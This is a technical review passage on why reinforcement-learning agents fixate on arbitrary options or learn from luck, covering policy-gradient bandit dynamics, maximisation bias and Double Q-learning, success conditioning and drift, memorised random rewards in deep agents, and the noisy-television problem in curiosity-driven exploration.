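Worse arms make fixation on one of the good ones more likely. Suppose arms 1 and 2 are equally good and the rest are worse. In Lattimore's equation, the log of π(1)/π(2) now has a drift of

η(π(1) − π(2)) × R,

where R is the difference between the best arm's expected reward and the policy's. If arm 1 is ahead by luck, its lead tends to grow. Both good arms gain probability at the expense of the bad ones, but the agent chooses arm 1 more often and so reinforces it more. This continues until the bad arms have almost disappeared and R is close to zero.

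The same process can make the agent miss a slightly better arm. Lattimore studies a bandit in which the best arm beats the runner-up by a small gap Δ and all the others by 1. He proves that policy gradient effectively "picks a winner" between the top two at random under these conditions:

- the number of arms, k, is at least a constant times log(n/Δ), where n is the number of plays;
- the step size is at least a constant times Δ² and at most a constant divided by k.

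The expected regret is then at least a fixed fraction of nΔ, the regret of an agent that always chooses the second-best option. With a gap of 0.002, Δ² is 0.000004, so even a step size that seems tiny can be too large.

The threshold is Δ² because, early in training, noise gives one of the top two arms a lead of order √η, while the real gap contributes an advantage of order Δ. The disappearance of the bad arms magnifies both at about the same rate, so noise determines which arm wins if √η is much larger than Δ. By the time the bad arms are negligible, either of the top two may have almost all the probability. If it is the second-best arm, the agent has to relearn from a very poor starting point.

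Lattimore simulated the ordinary algorithm 40 times at each of six step sizes, with a gap of 0.002, and saw the same behaviour. A repeat with three arms suggested that the effect needs more than one bad arm. With only two arms, a step size just below the gap is small enough to keep regret near its optimum.

He also proves that if the step size η is at most Δ²/(8 log(2n²)), regret is at most of order k log(k) log(n)/η. For a gap Δ of 0.1 and n = 1,000,000 plays, that limit on η is about 0.000044. A companion paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), extends the result to ordinary updates and allows several arms to tie for best. But its regret bound, like others, doesn't show how the agent divides its choices among the tied arms.

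Jia and Ouyang prove that, when one arm is best, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of plays for step sizes up to about 2Δ/k, if the rewards have a variance of 1. This range includes step sizes at which Lattimore finds that the agent settles on an arm at random. The two results are compatible because Jia and Ouyang's bound includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of arms, while Lattimore's result covers only runs whose length is at most exponential in the number of arms. With 20 arms and gaps like those in Lattimore's simulation, the constant exceeds 10⁴⁸. The agent eventually finds the best arm, but perhaps not within any practical amount of training.

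*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that policy gradient eventually reaches the best arm with any constant step size, whereas earlier theory required a step size below about 0.00007 on the paper's four-armed test problem. But large steps can quickly raise one arm's score, after which the updates become small and progress stalls for a long time.

### Committal behaviour

Williams noticed in 1992 that the baseline can affect which output a policy converges on. He wrote that if rewards are always positive and there is no baseline, the policy performs a biased random walk and may converge on the worse of two outputs. A baseline between the two outputs' rewards makes every update favour the better output.

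Researchers usually choose a baseline to reduce the variance of the updates. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* that variance doesn't fully explain a baseline's effect. They used three arms that always paid 1, 0.7 and 0, and started from a policy that strongly favoured the worst arm. They compared two baselines that give updates the same variance, one 0.5 above the minimum-variance baseline and one 0.5 below it. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm, but some runs with the lower one ended on the arm that paid 0.7.

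When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. A high baseline makes the agent more likely to try something else, because most rewards fall below it.

This experiment used natural policy gradient, a variant that adjusts each update for its effect on the policy's probabilities. With a softmax policy, it adds η(r − b)/π(A) to the chosen arm's score and leaves the other scores unchanged. Updates in plain policy gradient shrink as an arm's probability approaches 1, but with natural policy gradient that arm's score still rises by at least η(r − b) each time its reward exceeds the baseline.

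The next table shows what happens when both arms always give a reward of 1 and the agent keeps choosing arm 1. As before, the step size is 1 and there is no baseline.

| Choices of arm 1 in a row | Plain policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 87% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 99.999% |

The chance of choosing arm 1 on every trial is the product of these probabilities (0.50, 0.88, 0.96 and so on). For natural policy gradient, the factors approach 1 so quickly that the infinite product is about 0.41. Arm 2 has the same chance, so in about 82% of runs the agent only ever tries one arm.

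For the plain method, the infinite product is zero. After t choices of arm 1 in a row, the chance of choosing arm 2 is about 1/(2t). This shrinks slowly enough that the agent is certain to choose arm 2 eventually, but it can take a long time. An agent that has chosen arm 1 on its first 1,000 trials has about a 32% chance of reaching trial 10,000 without trying arm 2.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) turns this comparison into a general measure, the committal rate. If an agent chooses the same arm forever, the committal rate is the largest α for which the probability of choosing any other arm after t choices shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. The plain method's rate is 1, while natural policy gradient's is infinite because the probability shrinks exponentially.

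They prove that an algorithm cannot be sure of reaching the best arm if its committal rate on any worse arm is above 1. A low rate is necessary but not sufficient, since an agent that never updates has a rate of zero and learns nothing. Their proofs assume that each arm always gives the same reward, so they do not cover noisy rewards. They do show that Williams's random walk does not end permanently on the worse arm under the plain method.

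Natural policy gradient can fail even when one arm is much better. In another experiment, Chung and colleagues used arms with rewards of 1 and 0 and set the baseline to −1, so that even a reward of 0 reinforced the arm that produced it. Over 100 runs of 200 steps, 5% got stuck on the zero-reward arm at the smallest of three step sizes, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. One remedy they propose is to sample actions from a separate distribution that ensures every arm is tried often enough.

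Mei and colleagues suggest running several agents and keeping the best. If each has a 22% chance of getting stuck, the chance that three independent agents all get stuck is about 1%. When the arms are equal, however, no agent is better than the others.

### Smaller steps and larger batches

A smaller step size delays fixation on equal arms but doesn't prevent it. The waiting times in the random-walk calculation are proportional to 1/η², so a step size ten times smaller makes the wait 100 times longer.

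When one arm is better, smaller steps also make the policy more likely to settle on it. With two arms, the drift towards the better one is proportional to the step size η, and the variance of the noise is proportional to η². In the continuous model, the probability that a policy starting at 50/50 reaches 99% on the worse arm before it reaches 99% on the better one is 1/(1 + 99^(Δ/η)). With a gap Δ of 0.01 and a reward variance of 1, this is 39% at a step size of 0.1, 9% at 0.02 and 1% at 0.01. But smaller steps slow all learning, including about large differences.

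Averaging the updates from a batch of N choices divides the variance of each step by N. Fixation then takes N times as many updates, and each update uses N choices, so the agent makes N² times as many choices before fixation. Dividing the step size by N without batches causes the same delay. Batches of a fixed size don't remove the risk of fixation in natural policy gradient, because Mei and colleagues' results still apply.

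### Entropy bonuses

Unlike smaller steps or larger batches, an entropy bonus gives the policy a reason to keep its options open. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. It is minus the sum of π(a) log π(a) over all arms, which is zero when the agent always chooses the same arm and largest when all arms are equally likely. With a bonus of weight T, the agent maximises

expected reward + T × entropy.

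For two arms, this total is highest when the log-odds equal (μ₁ − μ₂)/T. With any number of arms, the best policy makes each arm's probability proportional to exp(expected reward/T). The Q-learning agents in the monkey simulations use this choice rule, with T as the temperature. If the arms have equal expected rewards, their probabilities are equal too, so the bonus pulls the policy back towards an even split.

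If the arms differ, the bonus makes the agent choose the worse one too often. In a bandit whose arms give a reward 70% and 30% of the time, the best policy under the bonus has log-odds of 0.4/T for choosing the better arm. Probability matching requires log-odds of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the bonus produces matching when T is about 0.47. This matching isn't superstitious, because it comes from the objective rather than from chance pairings, but it still loses the usual 12 percentage points of reward. At T = 0.1, the agent chooses the better arm 98% of the time and loses less than one percentage point of reward.

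A weak bonus may not prevent fixation. With two equal arms, it changes the log-odds by −2ηTp(1 − p)z on average. This pull weakens near certainty, as the noise does, and the balance between them depends on the ratio of T to η. If the reward variance is 1 and the steps are small, the continuous model gives these long-run results:

| Weight of the bonus | Time with one arm above 90% |
|---|---|
| T = 10η | almost none |
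| T = η | 8% |
| T = 0.1η | 99% |

The best policy is an even split in all three cases, but at the weakest setting the agent's policy is almost never evenly split. A smaller step size therefore makes the same entropy bonus more effective.

Some rewards favour whichever option is ahead. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study language models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own sampled answers. They find that a term encouraging variety must exceed a threshold to prevent collapse onto one answer. In GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each answer against others to the same question, the threshold for a bonus on rare answers is two to three times higher if developers add the bonus after the method rescales the rewards instead of before.

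Entropy bonuses can also help agents that must cooperate without having trained together. Such agents may fail to coordinate if they have settled on different but equivalent conventions. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that a large enough bonus can stop agents from forming these arbitrary preferences, although it may leave them choosing almost at random. To fix this, the paper suggests having each agent take its highest-valued action after training. But it also describes a two-round game in which a larger bonus encourages arbitrary preferences, because favouring one action in the first round increases the total entropy across both rounds.

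## How do agents mistake good luck for good choices?

Policy-gradient training can settle on one of two equal arms without ever estimating the value of either. Agents that do estimate values usually act on the highest estimate, and an estimate is more likely to be the highest if luck has raised it. Agents that learn by copying successful episodes also copy some that succeeded only by luck.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

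Suppose several options have the same true value, and an agent's estimates of them have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the higher of two estimates is too high by an average of 0.56, the highest of three by 0.85, and the highest of ten by 1.54. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this overestimation "maximisation bias".

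The bias also affects people who make decisions by ranking estimates, as Smith and Winkler (2006) explain in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A manager who picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect some disappointment. The bias is smaller when the options' true values differ. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures, the average disappointment with three options is 0.85 standard deviations when their true values are equal, 0.54 when the values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart.

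In a bandit, an overrated arm gets more plays, and the results tend to correct its estimate. In a task with several steps, however, Q-learning can spread the error. Instead of moving an action's value towards the latest reward r alone, it moves the value towards

r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation).

The discount factor, γ, is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The highest Q-value in the target tends to be too high, so the target does too. The update then raises the action's own value too far, and that value may in turn be the highest one in the target for an earlier step.

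### Roulette and a walk across a grid

In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) tested the algorithm on roulette. The agent could place 170 different $1 bets or walk away for $0. Nearly every bet lost an average of 5.3 cents, so the best policy was to walk away at once. After each bet, the agent faced the same choices again. The discount factor was 0.95, and the agent updated the values of all 171 actions on every trial.

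With a learning rate of 1/n, the agent valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 trials. With a learning rate of 1/n^0.8, which falls more slowly, it valued them at $9.58 to $9.64. The true value of betting once and then walking away is −$0.053.

These averages are high because every bet is overvalued, not just a few lucky ones. All the bets lead back to the same table, so the luckiest bet's value enters the target for every bet. A bet on a single number pays $36 about once in 38 spins, so its payout has a standard deviation of about $5.76. After 100 trials, the average payout on the luckiest of the 38 numbers will typically be more than a dollar too high, and 95% of that excess goes into every target.

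The excess also fades very slowly. If every bet's value is too high by E, the next target is too high by 0.95E, so an update with learning rate α removes α × 5% of the excess. With a learning rate of 1/n, and ignoring any new luck, the excess is proportional to 1/n^0.05. It falls by a fifth between trial 1,000 and trial 100,000, and the next tenfold reduction takes 10²⁰ times as many trials. With a rate of 1/n^0.8, it falls by 78% over the same period, and the next tenfold reduction is complete by about trial 2.6 million. Q-learning eventually reaches the true values under either schedule, but under the first it takes too long for that guarantee to be of much practical use.

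If Q-learning overestimated every action equally, the agent's choices would not change. But walking away ends the game, so its target does not include a maximum over later action values, which luck could inflate. Q-learning therefore favours actions that keep the game going. UCB's deliberate optimism about an arm fades with repeated plays, but van Hasselt points out that Q-learning can greatly overvalue actions it has tried many times.

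His other test used a small grid in which the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. Each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, and the final action, taken at the goal, gave +5. The best policy reaches the goal in four steps and averages a gain of 0.2 per action, while wandering loses an average of 1 per step. Yet an agent that tries each of its four possible moves once from the same square has a 94% chance of receiving +10 at least once, so wandering can look profitable.

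Q-learning's overestimation gets worse with more actions and declines slowly with experience. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that, in a simple task with k equally good actions and n episodes, the overestimate is at least of order σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Halving this bound takes four times as many episodes. The number of actions grows fast when one value function covers a whole team of agents. For example, five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. *QSIM* (2026) derives an upper bound on the bias that grows with the square root of the number of agents.

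### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Van Hasselt's remedy divides the evidence into two sets. The agent uses the first set to choose the option that looks best and the second to estimate its value. Luck that made the option look good in the first set does not affect the second, so the estimate is correct on average for the chosen option.

This method, the double estimator, has the opposite bias. The agent sometimes uses the first set to pick a worse option, and the second set then gives that option's lower value. The result is therefore, on average, below the best option's value whenever the agent might pick a worse one. The table shows the average error in estimating the value of the better of two options when every estimate has a standard deviation of 1.

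| Gap between the true values | Highest estimate | Double estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.24 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.16 |
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.05 |

When the options are equal, the double estimator has no bias, because it doesn't matter which one is chosen using the first set of samples. It works best when the apparent differences between options are entirely due to luck.

Double Q-learning applies this to whole tasks. The agent keeps two tables of values, A and B, and picks one at random to update after each action. To update A, it finds the action with the highest value in A for the next situation, but uses B's value for that action in the target. It updates B the same way, with the tables' roles swapped. It can use both tables to choose actions, for example by averaging their values.

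In the roulette test, Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster than Q-learning and did not noticeably underestimate them. On the grid, it also earned much higher rewards, although after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting square was not much closer to the true value of 0.36. An agent can choose well with inaccurate values if those values rank the actions correctly.

Some bias can remain even with Double Q-learning. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) repeats a textbook test in which the agent explores on 10% of its moves, so even a perfect learner would choose the worse of two opening moves 5% of the time. Double Q-learning still chose the worse move slightly more than 5% of the time after its behaviour had levelled off.

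### The bias in deep networks

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. The best-known double version, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the next action and an older copy of the same network to value it. The copy shares many of the current network's errors, so the two networks' estimates are far from independent. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN overestimated its future rewards in 56 of 57 Atari games.

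They trained two sets of values on different batches of experience, each using the other for its targets, as in the original algorithm. The two sets shared most of one network. The method reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and gave better results in 47, and its overall score was 31% higher than Double DQN's.

Making the two more independent reduced the estimates further but did not improve play. With completely separate networks, the agent often underestimated its rewards, and its advantage over Double DQN fell to 23%. Giving each network its own store of past experience lowered the estimates again and substantially harmed performance. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that overestimation can help or hurt, depending on the situation. Their changes also affected how well the networks learned, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the bias.

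In *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025), agents that used the maximum in their targets had values pushed above the true optimum by noise, but they learned faster than agents that averaged over the actions their policy would take. The paper's method starts with the maximum and gradually moves to the average. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes other remedies, which average several estimates to reduce their noise or use an additional estimate to limit Double Q-learning's underestimation.

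### Copying gambles that paid off

More experience eventually corrects Q-learning's overestimates. It does not correct the error that arises when an agent copies successful records.

A Decision Transformer uses a network trained on a fixed collection of recorded episodes. The network learns to predict the next action from the situation and the return, which is the total reward the episode went on to earn. To use the network, a person enters a high target return. The agent then takes the predicted action, which is in effect the one that usually came before a high return.

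In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) use an example with three actions to show how this fails. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble averages −2.5, and their figures imply that it gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise. A second gamble averages −5 and never gives exactly 1. Each action appears equally often in the records.

If the target return is 1, the network considers only the episodes that paid 1. These include every use of the safe action and half of the uses of the first gamble, so the gamble's share is

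(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3.

The agent therefore gambles a third of the time and earns −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17 on average, when it could have earned 1 every time.

Unlimited data would only make the estimate of one-third more precise. The network correctly learns what fraction of the episodes with a return of 1 involved the gamble, but a good choice depends on the fraction of gambles that lead to a return of 1. Calculating that requires the failed gambles, and selecting only episodes with a return of 1 excludes them.

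The result also depends on how often the people or programs that produced the records chose each action. If they had chosen the first gamble 90% of the time and the safe action 10% of the time, the gamble would account for 82% of the episodes that paid 1, and an agent asked for a return of 1 would earn −1.86 on average. A higher target can be even worse, because an agent asked for a return that only a gamble can produce will always gamble.

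Paster and colleagues found the same problem in a version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. An agent conditioned on winning won about 57% of its games. Training it on all 5 million frames of data instead of 5% of them did not change its win rate.

To keep agents from mistaking good luck for good choices, ESPER replaces each episode's return with an average over similar episodes. One network sorts the episodes into groups, and another predicts what the environment will do next. The first network learns to form groups that reveal which actions the agent took but don't help the second network predict chance events. ESPER then calculates the average return of each group and trains the policy on those averages.

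In the gambling example, each group ideally contains the episodes with the same action. Episodes that take the first gamble are all labeled −2.5, whether they win or lose, so only the safe action is labeled 1. ESPER earned the full reward of 1 on this task and won 81% of its 2048 games. A strong value-based method also solved the gambling task, as expected since it averages over wins and losses, but won only 70% of its games of 2048. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can depend on how training happens to group the episodes.

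### When copying success improves a policy

Copying successes can reinforce lucky choices, but developers often train language models this way. They have a model answer many questions, keep the correct answers and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that, with unlimited data, this kind of training never lowers the success rate if "success" matches the real objective.

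The reason is easiest to see in a bandit where each play either succeeds or fails. Let s(a) be the chance of success with arm a, and S the policy's overall success rate. By Bayes' rule, arm a's share of the successes is

π(a, new) = π(a) × s(a)/S.

The policy therefore becomes more likely to choose arms with above-average success rates. The overall success rate rises from S to S(1 + I), where I is the variance of the arms' success rates s(a) under the old policy, divided by S². Russo calls I the action-influence. It is never negative, and it is zero when every arm the policy uses has the same success rate.

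In the 70/30 guessing task, an agent that starts by guessing at random and copies its correct guesses will choose left 70% of the time. This is exact probability matching, and it occurs only because the agent stops after one round of success conditioning. If the agent repeats the process with fresh guesses, it chooses left 84% of the time after two rounds, 93% after three and 99% after five.

The agent in the gambling example also improved on its data. After conditioning, it earns −0.17 on average, compared with −2.17 for choosing the three actions at random. Paster and colleagues object that this is still far from optimal, and an agent with a fixed dataset cannot collect more data for another round.

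Progress is very slow when actions have little influence on the outcome. In Russo's example, two arms succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Starting from an even split, one round raises the probability of choosing the better arm to 50.5%. The success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which closes only 1% of the gap to the optimum. It would take 230 rounds for the probability of choosing the better arm to reach 99%.

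Developers can speed this up by counting only high rewards as successes, but a high threshold can favour lucky choices over good ones. Russo describes 100 arms with rewards between 0 and 1. One arm reliably gives rewards close to its average of 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but are volatile, with most rewards near 0 or 1. The next table compares the reliable arm with a typical volatile one. In its first row, the chance of counting a play as a success equals the reward, which preserves the real objective.

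| What counts as success | Reliable arm | Volatile arm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance equal to the reward | 90% | 50% |
| Reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% |
| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% |

The middle threshold distinguishes the arms more clearly than the faithful measure does, so the policy improves faster. At the highest threshold, the volatile arm succeeds four times as often as the reliable one, and copying successes makes the policy worse.

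### Drift when actions have no influence

If reward doesn't depend on the action, every arm has the same success rate and Russo's formula leaves the policy unchanged. But the formula assumes unlimited data, and a real agent has only a limited number of successes, M. The rewarded actions are then a random sample of the agent's own choices.

Suppose the agent chooses option 1 with probability p. After collecting M successes, it sets p to option 1's share of them. The expected new value is still p, but chance gives it a variance of

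p(1 − p)/M.

With 100 successes and an even split, p typically moves by about 5 percentage points. The next round starts from the new value, and p has no tendency to return to the old one. Eventually all M successes come from the same option. The other option's probability is then zero, so it can never appear in the sample again.

The agent therefore always fixates on one option, even though the options don't differ in reward. Since the expected value of p, the probability of choosing option 1, never changes, the chance of ending on option 1 equals its starting probability. An agent that starts with a 70% probability of choosing option 1 will end on it in 70% of runs.

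Biologists call this process genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no effect on survival spreads or disappears by chance. A standard approximation from population genetics puts the average time to fixation from an even split at about 1.39M rounds, or 139 rounds for M = 100. Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, prove that the time is proportional to M for an optimisation method that repeatedly samples candidate solutions, keeps the M best and refits its probabilities to them. The feature they track becomes fixed even though it has no effect on a candidate's score.

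Moving the policy only part of the way to the new sample delays this. If the policy moves a fraction ρ of the way each round, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to M/ρ², so moving a tenth of the way takes about 100 times as many rounds. Smaller policy-gradient steps cause the same kind of delay. The methods are related because, as Russo shows, if an agent takes a single gradient step towards its successes before collecting new ones, the expected update has the same direction as REINFORCE's.

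Options the agent rarely chooses are the most likely to disappear by chance. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), which studies text models refitted to their own output, gives the chance that a word with frequency p is missing from M sampled words as (1 − p)^M. By the same formula, an option that the agent chooses 1% of the time has a 37% chance of disappearing in one round with 100 successes. Even the best option can disappear if its advantage is too small to make up for its rarity.

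Drift can also overwhelm a small difference between common options, so repeated rounds with small samples can make the policy worse even though a round with unlimited data cannot. In Russo's bandit with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, the first round shifts the policy by an average of half a percentage point towards the better arm, while sampling noise at M = 100 is ten times as large. Under the approximation from population genetics, the chance that repeated imitation ends on the worse arm is 45% at M = 10, 12% at M = 100 and negligible at M = 1,000.

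Noise also complicates a test that Russo suggests. In his exact theory, the relative improvement in a policy's success rate equals a measure of how far the policy has moved, so developers could estimate the improvement without running the new policy. But with two equal arms and M successes, sampling alone moves the policy by 1/M on this measure. At M = 100, this looks like a 1% improvement, 100 times the real improvement in his two-armed example.

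Designers can set a minimum probability for each option so that none is lost permanently. The policy can still drift to that minimum, and *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) notes that probabilities near the limits tend to stay there longer. Russo suggests adding exploration during data collection, which would keep producing examples of options that the policy has almost stopped selecting.

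## What do deep networks learn from rewards that are noise?

The bandit agents in earlier sections could credit a lucky reward only to one of a few arms. A deep network often chooses its actions based on an entire game screen, so it can connect a lucky reward to almost any detail on the screen. What it learns depends on whether the same lucky rewards recur.

Suppose a game decides at random whether each door hides a prize. If it decides again on every visit, an agent can't use past prizes to predict the next one. But computer programs usually make random numbers from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. If the game uses the level's number as its seed, a door that hides a prize in level 12 will hide one every time the agent plays that level. The agent can't predict the prize on its first visit, but it can memorise where it is for later visits.

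### Memorising random rewards

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of this fixed noise agents can memorise. Their agents moved through grid mazes where some objects gave positive rewards and others negative ones. The best possible score on every level was 2.1. The researchers trained the agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on other levels. For training, they used A3C, a policy-gradient method that runs many copies of a game in parallel.

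In some runs, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training levels with probability p. The level's number determined the flips, so an object that had turned from good to bad stayed bad whenever the agent returned to that level. Rewards in the test levels kept their normal signs.

When the sign of a reward is flipped at random with probability p, an object normally worth r is worth (1 − 2p)r on average. At p = 0.2 this is 0.6r, so an object's appearance still helps predict its reward. At p = 0.5 the average is zero, and the training levels contain no information about which objects are good on a new level. The table gives average training and test scores for the three best agents in the simplest mazes.

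| Training levels | No flips (train / test) | 20% flipped (train / test) | 50% flipped (train / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

With half the reward signs flipped, agents trained on 10 or 100 levels still earned a perfect training score but scored below zero on the test. At 10,000 levels the network could not memorise every flip, but it still scored 1.2, well above the negative score of an untrained agent. A larger network reached 1.6.

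When 20% of the signs are flipped, the agent can also learn the rule that most objects keep their usual sign. With ten levels, it doesn't need this rule because it can memorise each object separately. With 10,000, there are too many exceptions to memorise, so it has to rely on the rule. Its training score falls to 1.6, but its test score rises to 1.5.

A memorised reward becomes a superstition when the agent carries it over to a new level, where the same object's reward doesn't depend on the old flip. In the training levels the memory is accurate, because the object gives that reward every time.

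Researchers had often tried to prevent memorising by adding randomness to the game. They started the agent in random places, or used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. These measures work against programs such as Brute, which searches for a high-scoring sequence of moves without looking at the screen, because one disruption ruins the sequence. They didn't stop the maze agents from memorising, because those agents had learned which objects to collect on each level and could reach them from anywhere.

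Training with random starts and sticky actions improved test scores only a little, and the agents still fitted the random rewards almost perfectly. Testing agents on their training levels with the same disturbances didn't reveal the memorising either. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended testing on levels not used in training, even in games that already contain randomness.

A later textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), goes further and recommends holding out whole kinds of situations as well as random seeds. For an agent that manages a computer network, these situations might include link failures and sudden surges in traffic.

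Better remedies include data augmentation and domain randomisation, both listed in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Data augmentation usually means altering the images the agent sees, and domain randomisation varies the simulated world during training. Both replace some fixed details with changing ones that a network cannot memorise.

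In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on a single fixed environment with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, still generalised poorly. They kept improving in that environment while their scores on unseen levels stayed low. Randomising the environment helped, as did adjusting the training reward according to the agent's total scores on separate validation levels.

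### A ritual before the payout

*Superstition in the Network* used A2C, a close relative of A3C, to train agents on four video games designed to mislead them. Each game had five agents, trained from different random seeds. The behaviour the paper calls superstitious appeared in Invest, where the player collects a few coins and can then hand points to three bankers. The green banker takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 ticks of the game's clock. The red one takes 7 and returns 15 after 60 ticks, and the blue one takes 5 and returns 10 after 90.

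All five agents learned nearly the same routine. They collected the coins, invested with the green banker, ran to a corner on the far right and waited. When the banker returned with the money, they ran back, invested again and went back to their corner. Some used the top corner and others the bottom one. They would have earned more by waiting next to the banker, because they could have reinvested sooner.

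The researchers assume that the agents first wandered off after investing and happened to be in that spot when the money arrived. A2C could well produce such a habit. Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that policy-gradient methods like A2C make the actions before a reward more likely, whether or not they helped cause it. The undeserved credit eventually averages out, but this can take a long time.

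The alternative compares how likely the agent was to take an action with how likely it is to have taken that action given what happened later. If both probabilities are 30%, the action probably made no difference and should get no credit. A straightforward version of this method barely learned to play Atari games. An improved version beat A2C on many games where it is hard to tell which actions matter, provided that it could estimate the second probability accurately.

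The evidence for superstition in Invest is thin. It comes from five agents on one level, and the proposed explanation for the behavior is a guess based on recordings of their play. The reward wasn't random either, since every investment paid back after a fixed delay.

The researchers noticed that the walk to the corner took about as long as the money took to arrive, and suggest that the agents also used their movement to predict the payout. This would explain why all five agents went to the far right. Only their choice between the top and bottom corners varied as we would expect by chance.

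A simple check would be to show the agents a timer and see whether they stopped walking to the corner. The Invest study reports no such check. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a similar control to study whether memory helps agents in a grid world, giving the current time step to agents without memory. It also separates the variation in scores due to training seeds, maps and repeated evaluations.

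### Why larger batches help

Developers at a game studio increased the batch size to prevent superstition in agents for a three-a-side skating game (Iskander, Alonso et al., 2020, *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*). When one player scores, the whole team gets a reward and the other team gets a penalty, so a player can receive a reward while doing something irrelevant.

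Averaging helps because chance pairings of actions and rewards tend to cancel out. Suppose a team scores in half of its matches, earning a reward of 2 each time, and one player makes a pointless jump in a random half of them. The average rewards with and without the jump will typically differ by about 0.2 over 100 matches and about 0.02 over 10,000. A pass that raises the chance of scoring by 5 percentage points adds 0.1 to the average reward, so luck can easily hide its value over 100 matches but not over 10,000.

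This works only if the matches are independent. A thousand moments from one match share the same goal, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand matches. As with equal arms, larger batches slow the drift towards a useless action but don't reverse it.

Iskander and colleagues also blocked actions that a player could not perform at that moment, which they considered essential to overcoming superstition. A blocked action can't get credit for a teammate's goal. Their approach worked in practice, but they don't report what happened with smaller batches, so their account doesn't show how much the batch size contributed.

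Larger batches cannot remove a false link that is present throughout the training data. If an agent trains on the same ten levels, a larger batch only gives a more precise estimate of the fixed rewards in those levels. The misleading cues that Yang and colleagues planted also held throughout training. One, a label resembling a web reference, appeared before every factual question and before no maths questions. After training, their agent searched the web on 40% of simple maths problems that carried the label and on 1% of the same problems without it.

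The false link formed only with a tool that the agent had learned to use well. Cues that suggested programming had little effect on the agent's use of code when the researchers attached them to maths questions, and the agent made little progress on those questions. As an agent gets better at a task, it may therefore become more likely to pick up a misleading cue along with the skill.

### The noisy-television problem

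Some agents seek out randomness because they are rewarded for it. In many games, points are so rare that an agent acting at random may never earn any, so designers often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates itself, to encourage it to explore.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used surprise as the intrinsic reward, measured as a network's error in predicting what the agent will see next. Familiar places become predictable and stop yielding reward, so the agent moves on to new ones. With no other reward, their agents collected more points than random play in at least 70% of 48 Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., increasing the number of games running in parallel from 128 to 2,048 helped the agent discover 11 levels, although this also gave it 16 times as much experience per update.

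The method fails when the agent finds something that stays unpredictable. For example, a television might show one of eight channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. A perfect predictor would give each channel a probability of 1/8. If surprise is measured as −log₂(probability), the agent earns 3 bits per press however long it watches, but nothing in a corridor it has learned to predict.

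Burda and colleagues created this situation in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the last room. Agents that received only this reward never found the goal. With curiosity added, agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if trained long enough.

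The agent in front of the television isn't superstitious, because pressing the button causes the reward. The problem is that the reward is designed as if unpredictability were a sign that there is something to learn.

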